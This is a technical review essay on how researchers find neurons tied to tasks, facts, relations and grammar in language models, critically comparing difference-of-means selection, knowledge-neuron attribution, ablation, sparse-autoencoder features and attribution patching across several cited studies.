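The two sets of prompts are far from matched. Besides the questions about capitals and continents, the reasoning set includes puzzles from linguistics olympiads. In one, the model is given sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with English translations, and has to translate new ones. Fartale and colleagues chose such puzzles because a model can't solve them from memory. This is sensible, but it fills the reasoning set with unfamiliar words and long lists of examples. Any neuron sensitive to these will have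 a large difference of means whether or not it contributes to reasoning, which may be why so many neurons passed.

Some of the paper's claims also go beyond its evidence. The abstract reports a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but according to the methods section, all the analysis used a single Qwen model. The conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work.

The claim about depth has a similar problem. Fartale and colleagues write that layers 0 to 6 mostly support recall and that layers 17 to 27 concentrate reasoning. But their table of layers that stayed specialized under cross-validation lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, and 15 layers for recall (3 to 6, 8 to 15, 17, 19 and 25). Two of the three reasoning layers are near the input, and three of the four listed layers between 17 and 27 are recall layers. Layer 22, which they describe as a hub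 of reasoning neurons, is in neither list.

The same table makes the ablation harder to interpret. Zeroing 15 of a model's 28 layers would almost certainly ruin its reasoning too, so the study must have disabled a much smaller selection of recall components. Without knowing which ones, it is hard to say what the double dissociation separates. The ablations address the right question, but I would not put much weight on the result until someone repeats the study with matched prompts and ablates only neurons.

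### Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences

BLiMP has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, and they are much more closely matched, with the two sentences in a pair almost identical. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied the language-network procedure to these pairs in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to select the top 1% of residual-stream coordinates and zeroed those coordinates. They then used the other half to test whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

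Removing the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random coordinates. Gemma and Mistral account for most of the difference, with drops of 20.91 and 12.72 points. The drop averaged only 3.9 points across the other five models, including 0.76 in DeepSeek. The result also depends on the number of coordinates removed. At 0.5%, the drops were 5.34 points for selected coordinates and 0.97 for random ones. At 5%, they were 15.17 and 12.72, so most of the damage came from removing that many coordinates, regardless of which ones.

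The selections were very stable across the two halves of the data. Depending on the phenomenon, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their coordinates, compared with 1% expected by chance. But phenomena with more stable selections did not show larger drops in accuracy.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also repeated the selection using only grammatical sentences, half of them labelled "ungrammatical" at random. The overlap fell to about 1%. They conclude that neither sentence templates nor coordinates with unusually large activations explain the stability. The check works for large activations but is less convincing for templates, because random labels also remove any systematic difference in wording between the correct and incorrect sentences.

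Comparing grammatical phenomena gives better evidence against a wording effect. Two of the BLiMP tests concern agreement between a determiner and a noun. One creates the error by changing the noun, as in "those dog", and the other by changing the determiner, as in "that dogs". The coordinates selected for the two tests overlapped by 86%, which is hard to explain unless many of them respond to the mismatch itself. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between a noun and "herself", also shared 15% to 23% of their coordinates, while agreement and other kinds of grammar shared 6% to 8%.

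But some of the shared coordinates may respond to surprising words rather than to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The coordinates that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement coordinates by 13%. They take this as a sign that the agreement coordinates mainly capture grammar, since different kinds of agreement overlap more with each other. But the difference is small, and the agreement coordinates overlap much less than 13% with those for other kinds of grammar.

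A language model has to check agreement in both sentences of a pair, so in the simple model $o(p)$ is 1 for both and the contrast cancels the response to the operation, leaving only the response to the outcome of the check. The main ablation test also did not show whether removing the coordinates for one phenomenon leaves the others unaffected. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational and say that the shared agreement units need further causal tests.

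### The same question answered from memory or by inference

Huang and colleagues compared cases where the inputs and the question were the same but the model behaved differently. In their colour task, a prompt might include statements that Vicky is an eagle, that Rose is an eagle and that Rose is crimson, then ask for Vicky's colour. The statements imply crimson, but the training data associated Vicky with another colour, such as red. Answering "crimson" counts as generalization, and answering "red" counts as memorization. Reordering the statements sometimes switched the model between these two answers, although the correct answer stayed the same. They collected pairs of prompts where this happened, along with pairs from the addition task in which swapping two numbers had the same effect.

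Huang and colleagues have the strongest design of the four because both of their prompts contain the same words in a slightly different order, so nearly every content term in the simple model cancels. By contrast, sentences and non-words share almost no vocabulary, the recall and reasoning prompts differ in length and subject, and even a BLiMP pair differs in the word that makes one sentence wrong. The differences Huang and colleagues found were small in early layers and grew towards the output, as expected if the words are the same and only the processing differs.

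They tested the selected coordinates by adding a multiple of each one's difference of means while the model was running. The table shows what the models did after a shift towards the opposite behaviour. "Other" means the output was neither the inferred nor the memorized answer.

| Model and task | Intended change | Changed as intended | Kept original behaviour | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | Memorized to inferred | 83.7% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
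| GPT-2, colours | Inferred to memorized | 35.8% | 33.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-2, addition | Memorized to inferred | 70.3% | 28.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2, addition | Inferred to memorized | 67.6% | 14.7% | 17.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2, colours | Memorized to inferred | 65.9% | 19.5% | 14.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2, colours | Inferred to memorized | 50.9% | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2, addition | Memorized to inferred | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
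| LLaMA 3.2, addition | Inferred to memorized | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |

The successes in the first direction are informative because the shift is the same for every prompt, so it cannot contain the sum of four particular numbers or the colour that a particular text implies. When LLaMA gave the correct sum after the shift, some other part of the model must have computed it. The coordinates therefore seem to influence which process determines the answer, and do not just carry the answer. This is close to what the view predicts for task-specific units, although these would be units that affect which operation is used, not units that carry it out. The contrast would miss a neuron that adds numbers on both prompts, because its activity would cancel out.

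Steering towards memorization worked less well in all four comparisons and always produced more "other" outputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that generalization is easier to induce. Memorization may also be harder because a single shift cannot specify which colour goes with which name, so the model has to supply the pairing itself. According to their supplement, each name appeared with 5 of 24 colours in training. If any of the five counts as memorized, a model naming colours at random would score about 21%, so GPT-2's 35.8% would be only about 15 points above chance.

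Coordinates selected on addition also switched LLaMA from memorized to inferred colours in 65.9% of cases, as often as coordinates selected on the colour task did, but from inferred to memorized colours in only 22.8%. Coordinates selected on the colour task rarely switched it in either direction on addition. A general switch between memory and inference should have transferred better between the tasks.

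The colour task is a cleaner test than the addition task because its memorized and inferred answers are both colours. In the addition task, the memorized answer is a code and the inferred answer is a number, so coordinates that prepare the model to write one or the other will also differ. Both tasks are somewhat artificial, because Huang and colleagues stopped training when the models showed a mixture of memorization and inference. Prompts whose answer changes with a trivial reordering are also probably ones on which the model was nearly undecided.

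The control is less convincing than the selection method. Huang and colleagues shifted randomly chosen coordinates by random amounts, up to the largest shift they had used for the selected ones. Every output was then classified as "other", so the random shifts apparently broke the model. This rules out that any large disturbance would steer the model, but other coordinates might still work if shifted by the same modest amounts as the selected ones. Steering also shows only that the selected coordinates can change the behaviour, and ablation would be needed to test whether the behaviour depends on them.

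Finally, the units that Huang and colleagues call feed-forward neurons may not be MLP neurons. The recordings come from the normalization step after the feed-forward layer in GPT-2, and from after the feed-forward module and the normalization that follows it in LLaMA. This description fits residual-stream coordinates better. In LLaMA, they also trained only small additions to the attention layers and left the MLP weights unchanged. The new memorized answers must therefore depend on changes in attention, and the existing MLP neurons could at most respond to those changes. Recording the hidden activations $a_j$ on the same pairs and ablating the neurons whose activations differ would test the view directly.

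## The view that facts and relations have neurons of their own

In a search for task-specific neurons, a neuron that responds to the content of the prompts is a false positive, but other researchers look for such neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact a model has learned, and called them knowledge neurons. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. Their version has 12 layers of 3,072 such neurons, or 36,864 in total.

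### Scoring neurons by their effect on the answer

To find the neurons for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, Dai and colleagues start with a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and proceed as follows:

1. They run the model and record each neuron's activation $\bar a_j$ at the blank.
2. They set the activation to zero and raise it back to $\bar a_j$ in 20 equal steps. At each step they compute the gradient of the probability of "Dublin", which is how fast this probability changes with the activation.
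3. They average the 20 gradients and multiply by $\bar a_j$ to get the neuron's attribution score.
4. They keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score on that prompt.
5. They repeat this for several paraphrases of the prompt and keep the neurons that pass on most of them.

The averaging approximates an integral. If $P(v)$ is the probability of "Dublin" when neuron $j$ has activation $v$, the score is

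$$\mathrm{Attr}_j = \bar a_j \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar a_j)\,d\alpha = P(\bar a_j) - P(0)$$

The score is therefore the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the neuron scores 0.15. It passes the fourth step if no other neuron scores 0.75 or more.

This equality assumes that only one neuron changes at a time. Dai and colleagues took 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. That is too fast for separate runs on 36,864 neurons, so they probably scaled many neurons together, and the scores would then also reflect interactions between neurons. Attribution patching, a later method, estimates such effects from a single gradient.

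Neurons that make the right answer less likely get negative scores, so the method drops them. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, changed the activations of random neurons in BERT and Llama 2. Increasing an activation was about as likely to lower the right answer's probability as to raise it. Searching only for high-scoring neurons may therefore miss much of what determines whether the model gives the right answer.

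### What the paraphrase filter removes

Some high-scoring neurons respond only to the wording or grammar of one prompt. Dai and colleagues reasoned that different prompts for the same fact would share the neurons for that fact but not the neurons for wording or grammar, so they filtered out neurons that the prompts didn't share. They used a dataset with 34 relations and an average of 8.6 templates for each. One relation appears as "is a member of", "belongs to the organization of" and "is affiliated with". A neuron that responds to the word "member" is useful only for the first template, so the filter removes it.

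But the filter keeps any neuron that contributes to something all the paraphrases share, and they share much more than the fact. Every prompt about Ireland's capital mentions Ireland, calls for a capital and has a city's name as its answer.

| What the neuron serves | Passes the filter? | Another prompt that should need it |
|---|---|---|
| One particular phrasing | No | Other text with that phrasing |
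| The fact Ireland–Dublin | Yes | None about other facts |
| The entity Ireland | Yes | Recall Ireland's currency |
| The answer "Dublin" | Yes | Copy "Dublin" from a passage |
| The relation capital-of | Yes | Recall Japan's capital |
| City names as answers | Yes | Recall where someone was born |
| Recall in general | Yes | Recall Japan's currency |

The paper's counts suggest that some of these other neurons are not filtered out. Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. A neuron specific to Ireland and Dublin should not also be found for Japan and Tokyo, so the shared neurons probably serve the relation or the type of answer. Some may instead serve a single answer shared by several facts, such as the same country of citizenship.

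The small number of neurons per fact results from how Dai and colleagues set their threshold. They first required a neuron to pass on 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five neurons per fact.

The filter can also remove neurons that a model does use to recall a fact. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that for many facts the neurons change with the query, and proposes that models select neurons according to the query. A neuron used for only one phrasing of such a fact would fail the filter.

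### Suppressing and amplifying knowledge neurons

Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so zeroing would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. For comparison, Dai and colleagues used the same filter but selected neurons by activation instead of attribution. Zeroing these neurons changed the probability by only 1.5%. They were nearly as active on random text as on text about the fact, so the comparison shows that high activation is a poor way to select neurons, but it does not test selection by difference of means.

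The 29% drop is less informative than it seems because the method selects neurons that lower this same probability when zeroed, and Dai and colleagues do not describe testing them on held-out prompts. The figure also does not measure how zeroing these neurons affects other facts.

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) measured this in two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT, by comparing the change in the relevant fact's probability with the change for a random fact of a different type. For neurons selected with Dai and colleagues' method, the ratio on English facts averaged about 2.0 in m-BERT and 2.6 in m-GPT, so the probabilities of unrelated facts changed roughly 40% to 50% as much as that of the fact the neurons supposedly store.

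Dai and colleagues also recorded the neurons' activations on sentences from the web. The average activation was 0.49 when a sentence contained both entities and the blank replaced the answer, and 0.02 when it contained only the first entity and the blank replaced a random word. A neuron that promotes city names would show the same difference, because only the first kind of blank needs to be filled with a city.

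In their examples, the neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that describe Dublin as the capital, with an average activation of about 6. On sentences that mention Dublin and Ireland without describing Dublin as the capital, the lowest averages were 1.3 and −0.3. These neurons seem to need the relation to be present, not just the two entities.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the facts of one relation and set their output vectors to zero. Doing this for places of birth roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers, on that relation but raised it by only 1% on others. For places of work, perplexity rose by 141% on that relation and 10% on others. So a method meant to find neurons for single facts also found neurons that matter for a whole relation.

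### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the main objection to this view in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They ran the same search on prompts where BERT had to choose between words like "that" and "those" to agree with a noun. The search found one neuron for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of the nouns paired with "that", and a second neuron for all nouns paired with "these" or "those". Both neurons were in the upper layers, where the search also finds neurons for facts.

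Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, such as "both" and "several", although the search had not used them. It had the same effect on "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun but occurs more often before plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which they do not consider knowledge.

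They also argue that the effects are too small. Editing the neurons for agreement overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

A model could have neurons for both plurals and facts, so finding plural neurons does not rule out factual ones. Dai and colleagues had already written that their method would apply to other types of knowledge. But the objection shows that a neuron can pass every step of the method without being factual. The plural neuron helps choose a determiner whatever the noun is, so it is closer to a task-specific neuron.

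The argument from small effects is weaker, because an answer can lose a third of its probability and still be the most likely one, and other neurons may be able to supply the same fact. The argument does count against the claim that a fact is stored only in these few neurons. *Knowledge Localization* responds to this kind of problem by keeping the idea of knowledge neurons but dropping the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of them.

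Balogh (2026) goes further in *Darkness Visible*, arguing that the neurons the attribution method ranks highest in the last layer of GPT-2 Small regulate signals that attention has already delivered and do not store facts. He applied the method to 20 prompts and found that eight neurons were each among the top 20 on at least 16 prompts. If separate facts had their own neurons, the top neurons should differ more between prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons also raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points.

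However, zeroing a single neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability. Either the neurons interact strongly or the ranking ignored the sign of the scores. The result also comes from one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether it extends to BERT.

### Neurons for a relation

Liu and colleagues searched for relation neurons in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. They chose 12 relations with more than 300 facts each, such as a company's CEO or a star's constellation, and held out 50 facts per relation. From the rest, they kept the prompts the model answered correctly and compared them with four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of a prompt, ranked neurons by their average precision in telling the two sets apart, and zeroed the top 3,000. These make up 0.36% of the 7B model's feed-forward neurons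 by their count, which includes some coordinates of the layers' outputs.

Accuracy on the held-out facts fell noticeably for most relations in both models. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons instead made little difference to accuracy on the facts used for selection. Some relations were much more sensitive than others. Zeroing 50 neurons cut the 7B model's accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while its accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 neurons were zeroed.

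The held-out facts had different subjects, so neurons for a particular company or star cannot explain the drop. But the prompts for each relation share their wording, so a neuron that responds to "CEO" would rank high and might be needed to understand the question. Liu and colleagues translated the held-out prompts into five languages and found that zeroing the neurons selected in English usually reduced accuracy in the other languages too, so a response to English words is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

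It is harder to rule out that some of the selected neurons promote particular answers. One relation links over 300 landmarks to only seven continents, so the held-out facts must share answers with the selection set. A neuron that promotes "Africa" could then rank high in selection and also affect held-out facts. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer distinct answers may depend on fewer neurons, as we would expect if some of the selected neurons promote particular answers.

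Zeroing one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on other relations. In the 7B model, accuracy on people's mothers rose when Liu and colleagues zeroed the neurons for any of five other relations. In both the 7B and 13B models, zeroing the neurons for CEOs slightly improved answers about company headquarters. Zeroing the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the 7B model but made them worse in the 13B model.

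One possible explanation is that answers compete. A neuron that promotes country names helps when the question asks for a country, but may lead the model to name a country when the question asks for a continent. Some of the smaller improvements may be noise, because with 50 test facts a single changed answer moves accuracy by two percentage points. Still, a neuron can clearly affect relations other than the one it was selected for, either raising or lowering accuracy on them. Reporting only how much accuracy falls on the selected relation would hide these effects.

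### Between a task and a fact

Facts can be arranged in a grid with a row for each entity and a column for each relation, so that each cell is one fact, such as Ireland's capital. A neuron for a single fact is used for one cell, a relation neuron for a whole column, an entity neuron for a whole row, and a general recall neuron for the entire grid. Dai and colleagues vary only the wording of a single fact, which cannot show how far a neuron's role extends beyond that cell. Liu and colleagues keep the relation fixed and vary the entity.

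In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) instead kept the entity fixed and varied the attribute. They wrote prompts about 200 well-known entities, such as prompts about Donald Trump's origin or role. For each entity, they then looked for the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the last token of the name, relative to its activity on generic prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers.

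Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a substantial effect specific to their entity. Yona and colleagues then replaced the names of these entities with "X" and set the neuron's activation themselves. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions it could answer when given the name, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron.

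This is some of the best evidence for factual neurons, but it comes mostly from one model, and the results were weaker in the other six. Multiplying by −3 also pushes the residual stream away from the entity, so it does not show that the model would fail without the neuron. Yona and colleagues also chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which they acknowledge can inflate the success rate.

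Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in the top layers, but the two results do not conflict. They recorded activations only at the blank, so they could not have found a neuron that responds to "Ireland" where the name appears.

At least two kinds of neuron therefore fall between task neurons and neurons for single facts. A capital-of neuron works across countries, while an Ireland neuron works across questions, so neither is a more general version of the other. Liu and colleagues also found overlap between relations. Neurons for CEOs overlapped with those for headquarters, which have the same type of subject, and with those for fathers, which have the same type of answer. Neurons for concepts such as "company" overlapped with those for matching relations, although most neurons appeared in only one of the two groups.

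Neither Dai and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested copying, so some of the neurons they identified may help the model produce a particular kind of word from any source, rather than help it recall the word.

### Facts that do not depend on one set of neurons

Ablation can also miss a neuron's role. Chen and colleagues describe a fact for which zeroing either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 has little effect, but zeroing all five makes the model lose the fact. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term in biology for different structures that can perform the same function. Unlike a pure backup, each set may also serve other facts, so removing one set can still impair the model's recall of those facts.

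In Chen and colleagues' formal definition, zeroing any part of the group must lower the answer's probability by at most a small threshold, and zeroing the whole group must lower it by more than a large one. Checking every group would take too long, so they looked only for pairs. They first kept the knowledge neurons that had little effect when zeroed alone, then zeroed these two at a time. They report such pairs in m-BERT, m-GPT, BERT and GPT-2.

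The search begins with neurons that have high attribution scores. If two neurons can fully replace each other, zeroing only one changes nothing, so a score that measures single ablations would be close to zero for both. The search could then miss these pairs, which are the clearest cases of redundancy.

It may also count pairs that are not substitutes. Suppose the right answer competes with one wrong answer, and its probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its lead in the model's final scores. The lead is 5, and two neurons contribute 3 each to it. Zeroing one neuron lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.88, while zeroing both lowers it to 0.27. This happens because their contributions add up and the lead stays positive when only one is removed, even though neither neuron takes over from the other.

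Liu and colleagues' data show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Across the 12 relations, the 7B model answered 103 held-out questions correctly with the top 1,000 neurons zeroed but incorrectly with the top 3,000 zeroed. When they zeroed only the 2,000 additional neurons, 78 of the 103 answers remained correct. So for most of these facts, the model could lose either group alone, but not both, and still answer correctly. This is consistent with one group substituting for the other or with their contributions simply adding up.

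In both cases, seeing no effect after zeroing one set does not show that the set plays no role. This is a particular problem when comparing tasks with facts, because if a model has spare capacity for a fact but not for an operation, ablation will make the operation's neurons look more important even if both sets contribute equally. Zeroing the sets together can reveal a hidden role, but it needs a control that zeroes the same number of other neurons, since larger ablations are more likely to disrupt the model in general.

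Chen and colleagues also used the neurons to check facts. For each type of fact, they selected degenerate neurons that were common among some of the facts, then classified other statements of that type as correct if these neurons were active enough. On English facts in m-BERT, this gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.54, compared with 0.36 for asking the model directly. But neurons that help check facts not used to select them are more likely to serve the relation than to store those facts.

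### Neurons compared with sparse-autoencoder features

If facts are stored in superposition, a single neuron may be too coarse a unit for any of them. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks are trained to rewrite activations as a larger set of rarely active features. They used existing autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B and 9B and the same dataset of facts as Dai and colleagues. To ablate a feature, they set it to zero, reconstructed the activations from the remaining features and put them back into the model. The table shows the relative drop in the right answer's probability after ablation and an interpretability score, which measures how well another language model could predict when each unit is active.

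| Unit | Drop, 2B | Drop, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the MLP's activations | 73% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 42% | 55% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| MLP neurons | 45% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The largest effects come from the residual stream after the MLP, but this also contains the output of attention and of all earlier layers. The fairest comparison is between MLP neurons and features of the same MLP activations, and the features still have a clear advantage. They also lowered the probability much more than random directions, which lowered it by only 5% and 3%.

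However, removing one feature can change many neurons at once, so ablating equal numbers of features and neurons can produce changes of different sizes. Imperfect reconstruction may also cause some of the drop. The comparison shows that features give researchers more control over an answer, but not that the features are specific to the fact.

Chen and colleagues tested the specificity of features and neurons by choosing five relations and varying the proportion of prompts about them from 0% to 100%. The selected features were inactive at 0% and became more active as the proportion grew. The neurons were active even at 0%, and their average activation changed little. This is good evidence that features separate groups of relations better than neurons do. Because the test mixed whole relations, it does not show whether a feature stands for a fact, a relation or a type of answer.

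Their last experiment is closer to a test of single facts. They trained the models on 1,500 invented pieces of private information, such as a person's social security number, then tried to erase them by zeroing weights in the MLP layers. When they chose the weights by features, the models failed on about 80% of the private questions and about 70% of rephrased versions, and still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly. When they chose the weights by neurons, the models failed on about 65% of the private questions and only about 25% of rephrased versions, and answered about 20% of unrelated questions correctly. The neuron-based edits thus damaged other knowledge more, yet the models could usually still give the private fact when the question was rephrased.

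## The view that neurons must be chosen by their effect on the output

A neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding $a_j w_j$ to the residual stream. If later layers do not respond to the direction $w_j$, the output stays the same however much $a_j$ differs between two sets of prompts. Researchers who take this view therefore rank neurons by how much the difference in each neuron's activation changes the model's answer, as Han and colleagues did.

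Activation patching directly measures a neuron's effect on the output. Researchers take two prompts that differ in one detail, run the model on the second, replace one neuron's activation with its value from the first, and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each neuron at each token. Llama-3.1-8B has almost half a million MLP neurons, so a ten-token prompt would need about 4.6 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients.

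### Deriving the estimate

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats the patch as a small change to the model and approximates its effect with a straight line. Suppose prompts $p$ and $p'$ have different right answers, $y$ and $y'$. The quantity to explain is the logit difference

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y')$$

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Hold everything about the run on $p'$ fixed except neuron $j$, and write $m(v)$ for the logit difference when the neuron's activation is $v$. Patching in the activation from $p$ changes the logit difference by

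$$\Delta_j = m\bigl(a_j(p)\bigr) - m\bigl(a_j(p')\bigr) \approx \bigl(a_j(p) - a_j(p')\bigr)\, m'\bigl(a_j(p')\bigr)$$

The first factor is the difference in activation. The second is the gradient of the logit difference, which equals $w_j \cdot \nabla_x m$, where $\nabla_x m$ measures how the logit difference responds to small changes in the stream after that layer. This second factor is zero if moving the stream along $w_j$ has no effect on the answer.

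Unlike the difference of means alone, the product of this difference and the gradient does not depend on the arbitrary scale of the activations, because rescaling a neuron's activations multiplies the difference and divides the gradient by the same factor.

To measure a patch's effect on the output, Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probabilities because most patching effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. The log-probability of the right answer does not control for a patch that also makes the wrong answer more likely.

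Researchers usually average the score over many pairs of prompts. A neuron can then score high even if its difference of means is zero. For example, its activation might be higher by 2 on half of the pairs, with a gradient of 0.5, and lower by 2 on the others, with a gradient of −0.5. The differences average to zero, but every pair has a score of 1.

### An example with four neurons

Let $p$ be "The capital of France is" and $p'$ be "The capital of Japan is", so that $m$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo". The table gives invented activations at the last token.

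| Neuron | Activation, France | Activation, Japan | Difference | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | −0.30 | 0.60 |

Neuron A has by far the largest difference in activation but almost no estimated effect, so neurons B and D rank above it. Neuron A may respond to European countries in a way that later layers don't use to choose between these two cities.

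Neuron C drops out because its activation is the same on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing. It may still matter on both prompts. If it helps with recall in general, a higher activation on the Japan prompt would make "Tokyo" more likely, which would explain the negative gradient.

This pair of prompts can therefore find factual neurons but not task-specific ones. Nanda makes a similar point about sentences that differ only in which of two names is the right answer. Comparing them doesn't show how the model recognizes what kind of answer a sentence needs, because both sentences need the same kind.

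Comparing "The capital of France is" with "The currency of France is" would find neurons for the relation or the answer. A general recall neuron is harder to isolate, because a recall prompt and a copying prompt with the same answer have no logit difference to measure. One option is to use a passage that gives a false capital, so that recall and copying lead to different answers. Attribution removes differences that don't affect the output, but researchers must still design the prompts so that the remaining differences reflect the task.

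### Where the linear approximation fails

The estimate uses the gradient at only one point, so it can be wrong when the gradient changes between the two activations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example equivalent to the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $f$ by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. The gradient at 0 is 5, so an estimate from that end would be about five times too large. Integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used, reduce the error by averaging the gradient along the path.

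Overestimates of this kind occur in practice. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy compared the estimates with the effects measured by real patching for connections between a model's components. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the measured effects.

Underestimates are worse for a search, because researchers usually check only the neurons at the top of the list. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) traced some underestimates to the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes to the scores barely move it, so the gradient is near zero even if the full patch would change the weight a lot. For attention, they recomputed the softmax exactly and used the linear approximation only for the rest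 of the model. The same problem could make a search miss a neuron that affects a later attention layer.

Neuron A might still matter, because its activation changes by 8 and a straight-line approximation is least reliable over a large change. Patching the neuron directly would show whether it matters.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. They add the next term of the expansion:

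$$\Delta_j \approx \delta\, m' + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2 m''$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two prompts, and $m''$ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. If neuron B's curvature is −0.4, the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5^2 \times (-0.4) = -0.45$, which lowers its estimated effect from 0.90 to 0.45. Zhang and Wang use the size of the correction relative to the first estimate, here 0.5, to decide which estimates to distrust. On Llama-3.1-8B, splitting the correction into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

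Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for the whole residual stream. This suggests that it may work for single neurons. But each estimate assumes that the other neurons stay fixed, so adding up the scores of a hundred neurons does not reliably predict the effect of changing them all.

### A small circuit for subject-verb agreement

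*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for this view. The researchers searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour. The model had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a verb that agrees with the subject. For each of four sentence templates, the researchers scored neurons on 300 pairs of phrases, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

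To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of all neurons outside it with their averages and measured how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ the value for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the value with every neuron ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should give a ratio of 0.

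They first scored neurons with integrated gradients. The resulting circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, but somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Switching to RelP closed the gap between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and according to the abstract, about 100 are enough to control the behaviour.

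RelP also multiplies the difference in activation by a gradient, but it computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds the attention weights, the normalization factors and part of each neuron's gate fixed at their values on the current prompt. This reduces a gated neuron to a product of two inputs. For a product such as 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 twice, or 12 in total, so RelP halves the gradient. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment.

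When the attention weights are held fixed, a neuron's score leaves out any effect it has by changing them. However, Arora and colleagues tested all of their circuits in the original model, so a poor approximation could not have made a circuit look better than it was.

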